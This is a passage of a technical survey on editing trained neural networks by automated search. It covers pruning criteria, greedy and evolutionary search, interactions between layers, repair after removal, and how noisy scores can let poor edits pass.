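# Preserving intended behaviour when trained models are edited by automated search

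## How a search program edits a trained model

Search-based editing changes a neural network after training. A program proposes a change to the network, scores the changed network on some data, keeps the change if the score is good enough, and then proposes another. Engineers use this method mostly to make models smaller and cheaper to run, and sometimes to correct a particular mistake. The program uses only the score to choose which changes to keep, so anyone who relies on the edited model is relying on the score and on a belief about what a good score shows.

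### What there is to edit

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1993) writes this as *o = F(w, in)*, where the structure *F* is fixed and the list of weights *w* determines which output each input produces. Training finds *w*. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) trains a network with only 13,586 weights to play an Atari game. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model used in several recent experiments, has about 0.8 billion weights, arranged in matrices that are grouped into 24 layers. The data pass through these layers in turn.

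The oldest edit is pruning, the removal of weights. In the simplest case, a program sets a weight to zero and holds it there. Esmat, Banisharif and Jannesari (2026), in *AgenticPruner*, point out that a network with zeros scattered through its matrices needs special hardware support, so engineers often remove whole neurons, attention heads (the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another) or entire layers. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it at lower precision. Storing a weight in 4 bits instead of 16, for example, means rounding it to one of 16 values. Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2024), in *EvoPress*, treat all of these edits as one problem, which is to choose a compression level for each layer so that the whole model fits a given size with the least damage.

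Other edits don't change the model's size. Knowledge editing changes what a model answers about a particular fact, such as who holds an office. The usual methods, which *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) summarises, compute a low-rank update, a change to a matrix that a few vectors can describe. Merging combines two or more models of the same structure, often by averaging their corresponding weights, and a search can choose the proportions. A program can also overwrite weights directly, for example by multiplying a block of them by a constant or adding something to it. In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found one such edit, of only 16 numbers, that more than tripled Qwen3.5-0.8B's accuracy on a set of maths problems.

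### The loop

In outline, the search goes like this:

```
current = original model
repeat:
    candidate = copy of current, with one proposed edit
    s = score(candidate, calibration data)
    if s passes the acceptance rule:
        current = candidate
until the stopping rule applies
return current
```

The quantity that the program scores is the criterion. For a model that sorts images into categories it may be accuracy. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and there the common criterion is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token:

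perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ) )

where p(tokenᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model gave the right token a probability of one in ten, on a geometric average. Lower is better. *CompressionBench* (2026) spells out one limitation: perplexity scores the model on fixed text, whereas a model in use has to continue from its own earlier output, mistakes included.

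KL divergence measures how far the edited model's probabilities *Q* lie from the original model's probabilities *P*:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

KL divergence is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. If the original gives two possible tokens 70% and 30%, and the edited model gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.02. Sieberling and colleagues prefer this criterion because benchmark tasks are narrow and slow to run, and they report that about 64,000 tokens of text are enough to judge a candidate reliably. Unlike perplexity, which measures how well the edited model predicts the text, KL divergence measures how closely it matches the original model, including the original's faults.

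The program scores its candidates on calibration data, which is usually a small set because every candidate has to run on it. When a program picks the best of hundreds of candidates on one set, the winner's score on that set is likely to overstate how good it is, so careful experimenters keep some data held out. Ling and colleagues use practice questions to decide on edits, validation questions to choose among finished runs, and test questions only at the end. *Weight Coding* (2026), which edits a commercial recommendation system, splits its data in half, searches on one half, and scores the model on the other half every ten steps to retain the best version. The second half is not held-out data in the strict sense, because its scores determine which version is kept.

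The rules for accepting an edit vary widely. Sieberling and colleagues replace the current model only if the best candidate scores better. *AutoPruner* (2026), which deletes layers from models that control robots, accepts any candidate whose success rate over a fixed number of trial runs reaches a set threshold. In *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, Kodathala and Vunnam (2026) undo a pruning step if it raises perplexity by more than 15% over the step before. Because each step is compared only with the previous one, five steps just inside the limit would roughly double the perplexity.

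The loop ends when the budget runs out, the model reaches its target size, or proposals stop passing. The program in *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (Yu, Serra and colleagues, 2022) swaps pruned weights for unpruned ones and stops if the best available swap would lower the estimated loss by less than a set minimum. Yu and colleagues found that refusing negligible gains gave better results.

In a hypothetical run, a search program edits a language model with 12 layers and a perplexity of 10.00 on the calibration text. The program tries removing one layer at a time, keeps a removal if perplexity stays at or below 10.50, and stops after three proposed removals.

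| Step | Proposal | Candidate's perplexity | Decision | Layers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | remove layer 9 | 10.18 | keep | 11 |
| 2 | remove layer 3 | 11.90 | discard | 11 |
| 3 | remove layer 7 | 10.41 | keep | 10 |

The result is a 10-layer model with a perplexity of 10.41. That figure reflects the removal of both layers 7 and 9; nobody has measured the effect of removing layer 7 alone. The program also did not reconsider layer 9 after step 1. This makes it a greedy search, which takes an acceptable change when it finds one and does not revisit earlier choices. On held-out text, the same model might well have a perplexity of 10.55, which is above the limit.

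### Where the proposals come from

Something has to determine that layer 9 comes up before layer 3. The traditional answer is a list ranked by importance. The crudest list goes by magnitude, smallest weights first. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), proposed to rank by saliency, which they define as the change in the training error that the deletion of a weight causes. Measuring saliency directly would mean deleting each weight in turn and scoring the network again, and they thought this far too laborious. So they predicted it. If *δuᵢ* is the change in weight *i*, the error changes by approximately

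δE ≈ Σ gᵢ δuᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢ δuᵢ² + ½ Σ_{i≠j} hᵢⱼ δuᵢ δuⱼ

where *g* stands for the slope of the error and *h* for its curvature. At the end of training the slopes are close to zero, so the first sum drops out. Le Cun and colleagues also dropped the sum over pairs of weights, because the full table of curvatures was too big to compute. Deleting weight *k* means changing it by −*u_k*, which leaves a saliency of

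S_k = h_kk u_k² / 2

A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 50 has a saliency of 0.25, and a weight of 1.0 with a curvature of 0.02 has a saliency of 0.01. Ranking by magnitude would delete the smaller weight, even though its saliency is 25 times that of the larger one.

A ranked list takes little compute to use, but its ranks go out of date as soon as the program deletes something. *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recalculates, after every removal, how much deleting each remaining unit would harm the model.

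A random sampler needs no theory of which weights are important. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes one that makes many copies of a model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, scores the copies, and combines the answers of the best few. According to *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026), this method can match gradient-based fine-tuning in sufficiently large models, although some of the high scores are partly luck. Random samplers are also useful as a control. Ling and colleagues ran one through the same loop as their language-model editor, and the sampler did about as well as the editor on one maths benchmark and worse on another.

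Evolutionary search starts from candidates that have already done well and varies them. Sieberling and colleagues' version keeps a single parent. It makes several copies of the parent and, in each copy, compresses one randomly chosen layer more and another less, so that the total size stays the same. It scores all the copies on a small amount of text, scores the few survivors on much more, and then compares the best of them with the parent. Because it keeps only one parent, this method is a hill climber, a search that moves only to a better neighbour. *SliMOO* (2026) instead maintains a population of layer-removal plans and ends with several that make different trade-offs between abilities, so somebody still has to choose among them.

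The newest proposer is a language-model agent, which receives a description of the model and the results of earlier attempts as text and returns the next edit, often with a reason. In *AutoPruner*, the agent names a set of layers to delete and a recipe for recovery, and an ordinary program rejects impossible or duplicate proposals before any are scored. Esmat and colleagues report that their pruning search succeeded 71% of the time with an agent, compared with 48% with grid search, which tries settings from a fixed grid. They count a result as a success if it falls within a computing budget, so these rates measure search efficiency and provide little evidence about preserved behaviour.

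It is unclear how much the choice of proposer matters. *Can Large Language Models Optimize Pretrained Neural Network Weights?* (2026) tried fixed, random, evolutionary and language-model proposals on a family of object detectors and found small gains on development data but no consistent improvement. In any case, the proposer only determines which candidates are scored. All candidates go through the same test, and passing it shows no more about an edit with a persuasive rationale than about a random edit.

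### The difference from gradient training

Ordinary training also improves a score step by step, but it has more information to guide each step. Gradient descent calculates in one backward pass how the loss would change with each weight, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. A search loop gets only one number per candidate, which doesn't show which direction to try next. This is a severe handicap for a model with hundreds of millions of weights.

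Search can use any score that a program can compute, such as the number of correct answers, the running time, or whether a robot finished its task, whereas gradient methods need a smooth loss. Search can also make edits that can't be divided into small changes, such as removing a layer.

The line between search and training is blurry in places. *Weight Coding* uses an evolution strategy, which scores 16 pairs of opposite random changes, uses all 32 scores to estimate a promising direction, and passes the estimate to Adam, a standard training optimiser. It needs no backward pass, yet it moves through the space of weights much as training does. Saliency rankings depend on derivatives, although the deletion itself is a yes-or-no choice. Some experimenters set the boundary with an explicit rule. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026), for example, forbids its language-model editor from using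 any backward pass, any optimiser or any iterative fitting of weights to a loss.

### From saliency to language-model editors

Le Cun, Denker and Solla worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories and tried their ranking on a network that read handwritten digits from postal codes, with 2,578 free parameters. The predicted error agreed well with the measured error for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the total. Beyond that the two came apart, in part because the neglected interactions between weights had grown important. With retraining, Le Cun and colleagues could delete some 60% and performance stayed almost the same. Hassibi and Stork then put the interactions back in. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full matrix of curvatures *H* and gives weight *q* the saliency

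L_q = w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq)

The program deletes the weight whose removal it predicts will raise the error least, then adjusts all the remaining weights to compensate, a step called repair. It repeats this until any further deletion would raise the error too much. This is the loop described above, except that the program predicts each candidate's score from the curvature instead of measuring it.

Later researchers changed what the loop worked on. In 2019 a group at KAIST in South Korea used search to correct errors in image classifiers, and by 2024 Sieberling and colleagues were searching over whole layers of language models. In January 2026 two groups (Kodathala and Vunnam; Esmat and colleagues) let language models choose what to prune. Later that year Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra, a frontier language model from OpenAI, the weights of other networks and had it read, fix and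 write them directly, without gradient training. They called this weight-space programming. Kundu describes their experiments and has repeated them with a different model. Older methods compute an edit with an algorithm, whereas *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes the language model as deciding for itself what to inspect and what to write.

### Edits that should change nothing, and edits that should change one thing

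The aim of compression is to reduce the computing resources needed to run a model without changing anything else. The original model is therefore the standard, and distance from it is a natural criterion for judging the compressed version.

Other edits are meant to change one behaviour and leave the rest alone. Examples are knowledge editing and the correction of a particular kind of error. Software engineers also call this correction repair, but in a different sense from the compensating adjustment after pruning. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) observes that pruning removes the least important weights, while targeted editing changes the most important ones.

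A criterion for targeted edits needs two parts, one for the change and one for everything that should stay. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, the KAIST group, wrote both into a single formula:

fitness = (N_patched + 1) / (Loss_neg + 1) + (N_intact + 1) / (Loss_pos + 1)

*N_patched* counts the formerly wrong answers that the edited network gets right, and *N_intact* counts the formerly right answers that are still right. The two losses measure smaller changes on the same two sets of inputs. If the losses are equal and do not change, an edit that fixes three errors and breaks three correct answers brings no net gain. On a classifier for small photographs, the method removed 27.5% of the most frequent type of error, and Sohn and colleagues found that it disturbed other behaviour less than retraining did. However, *N_intact* only covers the correct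 answers included in the set.

According to *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026), a good knowledge edit must carry over to equivalent versions of the edited question and leave answers to unrelated questions unchanged. But *WeightBench* (2026), which tests language models as weight editors, concludes that they still lack the precision to patch a fault or compress a large language model without catastrophic collateral damage.

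### From a kept score to kept behaviour

The usual argument for using an edited model is that the edit must have preserved the model's behaviour because it preserved the score. For a compressed model, "behaviour" means everything the model does. For a targeted edit, it means everything outside the target. The argument depends on four premises.

1. The program estimated the score accurately.
2. Models with equal scores behave the same case by case.
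3. The score tracks the function that developers or users want from the model.
4. Behaviours that the score leaves out did not move.

These premises overlap a little, because if two models gave identical outputs on every possible input, it would no longer matter what the score tracks or leaves out. But a score never establishes that the outputs are identical on every input, so each premise needs its own support.

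Accurate estimation depends partly on sample size. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* gives the standard error of an accuracy measurement as roughly 50/√n percentage points, which is 4.4 points for 128 answers. A model that scores two points higher than another on 128 separate questions may be no better.

Even a perfectly accurate score is an aggregate, so it can stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly both before and after an edit. After the edit, it may answer all 20 of the questions it used to get wrong correctly and miss 20 that it used to get right. The score would then be unchanged despite 40 flips, which are questions on which the model changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

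An edit can worsen a network's score while improving its function, as Le Cun and colleagues found early on. When they cut an entire layer out of a digit-reading network, the mean squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by half on new data, yet the network misread fewer digits in the test set than before. They took this as a sign that squared error was not the best objective for the task. An edit could also improve the score while making the network worse at its task.

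*SliMOO* notes that removing a layer can be harmless for language modelling but harmful for mathematics. A search that scored only perplexity on ordinary text would remove that layer and count the removal as a success, because its score doesn't measure mathematics.

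## Local optima and the order of edits

Even if the score is exact, the loop can finish with a worse model than necessary, because it evaluates one edit at a time and the effect of each edit depends on the others. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice, and the disagreement depends partly on what a program does to a model after removing part of it.

### Stuck relative to which moves

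A local optimum is a model that no single allowed edit improves, so which models are local optima depends on which edits are allowed. A program that may only remove layers will get stuck at certain models. If it may also swap a removed layer for a kept one, some of those models stop being local optima, because a swap improves them. If it could make any combination of edits in one step, only the best model overall would be a local optimum.

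Greedy pruning can get stuck with as few as two weights. If a neuron receives the same input *x* through two connections, one with weight +1 and one with weight −1, together they contribute *x* − *x* = 0. Removing one weight changes the neuron's total by −*x* or +*x*, but removing both changes nothing. A program that tries one removal at a time, and keeps only removals that leave the output unchanged, will therefore reject both removals and stop with two useless weights still in place. Someone using greedy pruning to isolate the part of a network that performs a task could wrongly conclude that both weights are necessary because removing either one does harm.

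The formula behind Optimal Brain Damage contains a sum over single weights and a sum over pairs, but Le Cun, Denker and Solla dropped the sum over pairs. This omission matters when two weights, +1 and −1, act on the same input, *x* = 1. If the error is half the squared change in the output, deleting either weight alone gives an error of 0.5. For deleting both, the sum over single weights is 1 and the sum over pairs is −1, so the true error is 0. Adjusting the remaining weights after each deletion also removes the local optimum, because once the +1 weight is gone, the best value for the other weight is 0, and the program will set it to 0 at once.

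The second example has three layers, of which the program must remove two.

| Layers removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| A | 1.0 |
| B | 1.2 |
| C | 1.5 |
| A and B | 5.0 |
| A and C | 4.0 |
| B and C | 2.8 |

One-shot ranking scores each layer once and removes the two with the lowest penalties, A and B, for a joint penalty of 5.0. Greedy search removes A, rescores the remaining layers, and then removes C, for a joint penalty of 4.0. The best pair is B and C, with a joint penalty of 2.8. Greedy search can't reach it because it first removes A, the layer with the lowest individual penalty. If the program could swap layers, it would reach this pair in one move by restoring A and removing B.

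Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, measured a case in which greedy search missed a better pair of layers to remove from a language model. The layers that did the least damage when removed alone were 27, 10 and 11, in that order. Greedy search removed 27 and then 10, which left a perplexity of 15.4535. Removing 10 and 11 would have left 15.4279, which is less than 0.2% lower. Finding out whether the gap is usually this small requires finding the true optimum and comparing it with the greedy result.

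### Why the costs do not add up

Write *c(S)* for the rise in loss from removing a set of layers *S*. If costs were additive, *c(S)* would be the sum of the individual costs, and ranking the layers once would give the best set. The Möbius decomposition measures the departure from this. It gives every set a term of its own:

μ(S) = Σ_{R⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|R|} c(R)

and the cost of removing *S* is then the sum of the terms of all its subsets. For a single layer the term is just its cost. For a pair it is the joint cost minus the two individual costs, so in the example above the terms are 2.8 for A and B, 1.5 for A and C, and 0.1 for B and C. If removing all three layers cost 9.0, the three single costs would account for 3.7 of that, the pairs for 4.4, and a term that belongs only to the triple for the remaining 0.9. The two cancelling weights have a pair term of −1.

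*Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) applied this decomposition to four language models. On the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, the gap between the actual damage from removing groups of layers together and the sum of the damage from removing each group alone averaged 21% of the actual damage for two groups and 50% for six. On Llama-3.1-8B, it grew from 7% to 25%. Adding up the individual damage is therefore a tolerable approximation for light pruning, but it becomes a poor one as more layers are removed.

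Many compression methods depend on a weaker assumption, which Sieberling and colleagues call error monotonicity: a lower sum of per-layer errors means a better model. These methods give each layer an error score for each level of compression, then choose the plan with the smallest total. The totals need not equal the true damage.

Sieberling and colleagues refute this with two pruned versions of Llama-3-8B. The second lacks every block missing from the first, plus others, so if the scores are non-negative, their sum can't be smaller for the second model. Yet its perplexity on Wikipedia text is 24.39, compared with 188.01 for the first, and it is also better on two other collections of text. Both are far worse than the original model's 5.54, so no one would want to stop pruning at either. The example still disproves the general assumption and shows that restoring part of a model can make the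 model worse.

Sieberling and colleagues' alternative, the evolutionary search EvoPress, scores whole models instead of adding up layer scores. To check it against a known optimum, they divided Llama-3-8B into 16 pairs of neighbouring blocks and scored all 8,008 ways of removing six pairs. EvoPress found the best one in its sixth generation, after 56 model evaluations. The result is impressive, though it covers only one small problem, and it suggests that this landscape has few poor local optima, at least when blocks are removed in pairs.

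### Every subset of layers

Su and colleagues ran the same kind of check on a much larger scale. There are more than ten million ways to remove 8 layers from a 32-layer model, too many to try, so they grouped neighbouring layers into pairs, giving 14 to 20 pairs per model. They then removed every set of up to six pairs (up to four on the largest model, Qwen3-14B) and scored each result on 16 short Wikipedia passages. They evaluated about 53,000 sets of layers, each with and without repair.

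Two kinds of interaction appeared in all four models. Removing any one of a few critical groups, usually the first ones, more than doubles perplexity. Pair terms involving these groups are large and negative, because a model that has already failed can't get much worse. Among the other groups the pair terms are positive, meaning that removing two together does more damage than the sum of the separate removals. This effect is strongest for close neighbours, fades over roughly 3 to 6 layers of distance, and is close to zero beyond about 10. The best pair in Ding and colleagues' example was a pair of neighbours, which goes against this pattern, but a difference of 0.2% in one model is weak evidence.

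It is unclear why neighbouring layers interact. Su and colleagues ruled out several explanations, including the idea that later layers make up for a single missing layer but not for two. The only explanation with any support is that nearby layers compute similar functions. It held on two of the models, weakly on a third, and not on Gemma-3-4B.

The interactions determine which methods do well when the model is not repaired after removal. When four or more groups are removed, the best set to remove in every model consists of two or three separate runs of layers. A single contiguous block is the worst shape because it contains the neighbours that interact most. Several published methods can only remove a single block, and at these budgets the best block gave a perplexity 18% to 588% above the optimum.

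One-shot ranking has nearly the same problem, because the layers that do the least damage when removed individually tend to be close together. With four groups removed, its choice was 33% worse than the optimum on Qwen3-1.7B and 581% worse on Gemma.

At each step, SLEB greedily removes the layer whose removal leaves the lowest perplexity. It scores the actual pruned model each time, so it accounts for interactions with everything already removed. It found the exact optimum in 13 of the 20 cases with at least two groups removed. In three of its seven misses, it ended one short move from the optimum, which kept a group that SLEB had removed early on. Greedy search therefore does fairly well here, and its failures often follow the pattern in the three-layer example.

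### Repair changes the best choice

All of this concerns pruned models left unrepaired. ReplaceMe, a recent pruning method, replaces each run of removed layers with a linear map. It records the original model's activations just before and just after the run, and fits the map by least squares to predict the later activations from the earlier ones. It then folds the map into the weights of the last layer before the gap, so the repaired model is no bigger than the pruned one.

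One map covers a whole run, so it compensates for the joint effect of its layers, including their interactions. Su and colleagues found that this repair reverses the ranking of shapes, so that the best set is a single block, or one block and one other run. The table gives perplexities at each model's heaviest budget.

| Model (perplexity before pruning) | Layers removed | Best set without repair | The same set after repair | ReplaceMe's own choice | Best set with repair |
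|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (26.5) | 12 of 28 | 229.2 | 80.2 | 99.5 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B (32.0) | 12 of 34 | 93.5 | 64.1 | 149.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (13.7) | 12 of 32 | 84.2 | 44.1 | 94.0 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-14B (15.0) | 8 of 40 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 21.3 | 19.1 |

On Qwen3-14B, repairing the set that was best without repair made the model worse. ReplaceMe chooses the block whose input and output are most alike, and this shortcut was 11% to 189% worse than the repaired optimum across the heavier budgets. The last column shows that even the best possible choice leaves Llama with more than twice its original perplexity, so a global optimum may still be a badly damaged model.

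Su and colleagues' remedy, greedy search under repair, also removes one layer at a time, but it repairs each candidate before scoring it. The program can compute the maps from stored activations of the original model, so each candidate needs only one pass over the calibration text, as in SLEB. On both Qwen models, the search found the repaired optimum at every budget they had enumerated, and it came within 0.2% of the optimum on Llama and 3.4% on Gemma. In larger tests, where it removed a quarter or three-eighths of the layers, perplexity was 4% to 29% lower than with SLEB followed by the same repair. On a 27-billion-parameter model with 16 of 64 layers removed, however, the two methods were within half a percent of each other.

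Su and colleagues also offer a way to choose a block with no search at all. They take the error *δ* that remains after repair at each token, multiply it by the gradient *g* of the loss at the same place, and add up the squares:

s = Σₜ (gₜ · δₜ)²

This applies the old saliency idea to what the repair fails to fix. It takes one forward and one backward pass through the intact model, and the block it selected was within 5% of the best block at 19 of 22 block lengths. At the heaviest budgets on Gemma and Llama, where the best choice is no longer a single block, its perplexity was two to three times that of the greedy search.

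Repair inside the loop has a partial precedent in *Hopscotch* (Eyceoz, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which removes attention blocks greedily and scores each candidate after briefly training a few scaling factors per layer. Unlike ReplaceMe's map, this repair uses gradients.

### Whether the search matters

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* that engineers should worry about the calibration objective before the search, which seems to make most of the effort put into search pointless. They used seven search methods to remove 7 or 9 layers from three models of about 8 billion parameters, and made no repairs. They ran each search once with perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, as the criterion, and once with a measure of how strongly the model prefers correct answers to commonsense questions. Changing the criterion and its data changed average perplexity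 by a factor of ten to a thousand, while changing the search method usually changed it by less than a factor of ten.

That comparison is a little unfair, since models chosen for low perplexity would be expected to have lower perplexity than models chosen for something else. The accuracy results are more informative, and they don't show the criterion mattering more than the search method. Switching criteria changed average accuracy on six question sets by at most 5.76 points, while switching search methods changed it by up to 7.51. Kim and colleagues report this asymmetry, and acknowledge that they used one random seed and changed the objective and the data together.

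In their tables, greedy search did worse than one-shot ranking in several cases, most strikingly when removing 9 layers from LLaMA3.1 8B to minimise perplexity on C4.

| Search | C4 | WikiText-2 | LAMBADA | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot ranking | 22.71 | 20.85 | 41.02 | 28.19 |
| Greedy | 21.71 | 34.77 | 93.28 | 49.92 |
| Beam search | 21.28 | 17.88 | 37.35 | 25.51 |

Greedy search beat one-shot ranking on C4, the only text that the program scored, in all six combinations of model and budget, by 0.01 to 5.54 points of perplexity. Its average result looks very poor because it did worse on Wikipedia text and on LAMBADA, a set of narrative passages, neither of which influenced the choice of layers. Accuracy didn't influence the choice either in the models pruned for perplexity, and among these greedy search was less accurate than one-shot ranking in four of the six combinations,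 by 0.1 to 2.2 points. Local optima can't explain these cases, because greedy search had found a better value of its criterion than one-shot ranking had.

Repair explains part of the difference between the two papers. Su and colleagues suggest that it explains much of it, since Kim and colleagues tested search only on unrepaired models. Without repair, SLEB already finds the best set in most cases, so a search that uses more compute has little left to gain, which agrees with what Kim and colleagues saw. But Su and colleagues also found one-shot ranking far from the optimum on Gemma without any repair. Kim and colleagues didn't test Gemma, and they compared the seven searches only with one another, so agreement among them wouldn't show that they had found the optimum. The searches also didn't always agree. With perplexity as the criterion, the sets chosen by two methods had on average 63%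 of their combined layers in common on the two LLaMA models, but only 36% on Qwen3 8B.

The best evidence for a reconciliation is an ablation by Su and colleagues. Removing repair from the search, while still repairing the final model, raised perplexity by 19% on average. Replacing the search with a single ranking of the repaired candidates raised it by 21%. The single ranking, which took 34 model evaluations, was therefore nearly as good as a full greedy search over unrepaired candidates, which took 303. Scoring the model that will actually run changes the objective more than the search, which supports Kim and colleagues' view. But once the objective was right, search still improved perplexity by about as much as correcting the objective had.

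### Ways out, and what they cost

Beam search keeps several partial plans at each step instead of one. With a width of two, it solves the three-layer example because it keeps both A and B after the first step and so reaches the pair B and C. Running time rises roughly in proportion to the width. On LLaMA3 8B with 7 layers removed, Kim and colleagues' greedy search took about 54 minutes, and their beam search, with a width of five, took almost four hours. The models found by beam search had the same perplexity on C4 as those found by greedy search in four of six cases and slightly lower perplexity in the other two. Beam search can still do worse than greedy search, because plans that look better halfway can push the greedy plan out of the beam. It also produces several finished candidates to choose from, which is useful if another property, such as safety, matters too.

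Swap moves start from a finished plan and exchange a removed layer for a kept one, repeating until no swap improves the plan. When 8 of 32 layers are removed, there are 192 possible swaps to check, compared with 228 evaluations for the greedy search that produced the plan. The result is only guaranteed to be a local optimum under single swaps. Su and colleagues added a restricted form of these moves to a greedy search without repair, using the same total computation as SLEB. The combined search found the optimum on every run in 16 of the 20 cases, and on some runs in two more. On Qwen3-14B with three or four groups removed, however, SLEB's choice is a local optimum under single swaps, so improving it would take two swaps at once. For four groups out of 20, that means checking 720 combinations instead of 64.

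An evolutionary search with a large population can keep poor candidates in case they lead to better ones. Sieberling and colleagues decided against this for language models because each evaluation takes a lot of compute and maintaining diversity means evaluating unpromising candidates. They recommend it only for search landscapes with many local optima. In Kim and colleagues' timed comparison, a genetic algorithm with a population of 16 took an hour and gave slightly lower accuracy than one-shot ranking, which took nine minutes.

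EvoPress has a convergence theorem. If the search must choose *k* units out of *n* and makes λ copies per generation, the expected number of generations grows no faster than *k*(*n* − *k*)/λ. But the theorem covers only linear scores, in which every layer contributes a fixed amount. With a linear score, a single swap can improve any set that isn't optimal, so the search can't get stuck in a local optimum. Sieberling and colleagues' counterexample shows that real models aren't linear. They argue that the landscape is close enough to linear for hill climbing to work, and their exhaustive test supports this for the one case it covered.

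Joint selection tries to choose everything at once. In the Combinatorial Brain Surgeon, Yu and colleagues look for the set of weights *P* that minimises

½ Σ_{i∈P} Σ_{j∈P} wᵢ Hᵢⱼ wⱼ

where *H* is the table of curvatures. The terms with *i* ≠ *j* are the pair interactions, so weights that cancel each other are cheap to remove together. An exact solution is out of reach for networks of any useful size. Yu and colleagues start from randomised versions of magnitude ranking and improve them by swaps, with no guarantee of optimality, and then compute the best repair for the weights they have chosen.

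The results are mixed. On a small digit classifier with 98% of its weights removed and no repair, joint selection kept 66.6% accuracy and magnitude ranking kept 32.3%. On MobileNet, a larger image classifier, with 70% of its weights removed, joint selection followed by repair reached 55.1%, while magnitude ranking followed by the same repair reached 55.5%. Without repair both were below 8%, so the improvement came from the repair, and joint selection added nothing. On a third network, the full method scored 11 points below its main competitor at one sparsity level.

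*Scalable iterative pruning of large language and vision models* (Rosenberg, Brubaker and colleagues, 2024) extends joint selection to language models by solving it for one small block of weights at a time and recalculating the slopes and curvatures at each step. It uses tabu search, which avoids going round in circles by forbidding the reversal of recent choices. The time needed to solve each block limits its size. Even a perfect solution for a block would be optimal only for the quadratic approximation, which gets worse as the weights move further from where they started.

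Su and colleagues tested an approximation of this kind, which estimated the damage from removing layers using only single-layer and pairwise terms. The set it ranked best was at least 189 times worse than the true optimum, because the large negative terms between critical layers made removing several of them together appear to do little damage.

A well-known theorem does guarantee a result for greedy search, under a condition called submodularity, or diminishing returns. A function *f* that gives a value to each set is submodular if adding an item to a small set gains at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

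f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T) whenever S ⊆ T and i is not in T

The area covered by radio masts has diminishing returns, because a mast adds less new area when others already cover part of its range. If a function with diminishing returns starts from zero and never falls when an item is added, a greedy search that adds *k* items obtains at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the value of the best set of *k* items.

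To apply this to pruning, let the items be the layers the program keeps, and let the value be the reduction in loss relative to a model with no layers. Diminishing returns would then require that no pair term in the loss increase from removing layers be negative. Critical layers violate this, because adding another layer barely reduces the loss while an essential early layer is missing, but reduces it a lot once that layer is back. Sieberling and colleagues' pair of Llama models also violates the requirement that adding an item never lowers the value. Finally, the theorem concerns a search that starts from nothing and adds items, whereas SLEB starts from the full model and deletes layers.

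Even if the conditions held, the guarantee would be weak. For example, a model with no layers might have a loss of 12 and the best pruned model a loss of 3, which is a perplexity of about 20. A search that achieved 63% of the possible improvement would end at a loss of 6.3, a perplexity of about 550. When greedy pruning works, it does much better than that, but the reasons to expect this are empirical.

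### A better optimum of the criterion

Anything that helps a search escape a local optimum improves the score on the criterion, but the model may not do more of what its users want. A stronger search can also exploit a flawed score more thoroughly. Results from Su and colleagues show how much a model's score can differ from its usefulness. The team removed 8 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers by several methods, repaired every model in the same way, and also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%.

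| Choice of layers | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No layers removed | 13.7 | 68.4% |
| ReplaceMe's block | 40.4 | 66.3% |
| SLEB, then repair | 23.6 | 28.4% |
| Greedy search under repair | 22.6 | 27.0% |

Greedy search under repair gives the best perplexity of the three, and ReplaceMe's block gives much the worst. The order is reversed on the exam, where the model with the worst perplexity kept nearly all of its ability and the other two did little better than guessing. Those two still put most of their probability on the four answer letters, so they hadn't simply lost the answer format. The exam depends on middle layers that have little effect on perplexity, and a search for low perplexity removes those layers. When Su and colleagues gave the same greedy search a criterion based on exam questions, it removed deeper layers, and the model kept 67.6% accuracy. Across their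 models, removing the layers chosen this way led to 1.7 to 4.9 times the perplexity of removing the layers chosen for low perplexity.

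## Why an accepted edit may not be an improvement

The argument for trusting an edited model has as its first premise that the program estimated the score accurately. Often it can't, because it scores each candidate on only a few questions, and a language model that samples its words gives different answers each time. One of Kundu's experiments shows how large this noise can be. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the weights of a network that plays Go, then tested the finished network against the same opponent in two batches of 128 games. The network won 91.8% of the games in one batch and 83.2% in the other, though its weights hadn't changed.

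Noise in the evaluation scores causes two separate errors. A useless or harmful edit can pass the acceptance rule by luck, and the highest-scoring of many candidates tends to have an inflated score. Even an edit that is a real improvement can have an inflated score, so fixing one error doesn't fix the other.

### How often a useless edit passes

Self-WSP, Ling and colleagues' experiment on Qwen3.5-0.8B, uses two acceptance rules. Under the looser one, the program tests each edit on two batches of 32 maths questions and keeps it if the edited model gets at least one more answer right in total and does no worse on either batch. The unedited model gets about 12% right.

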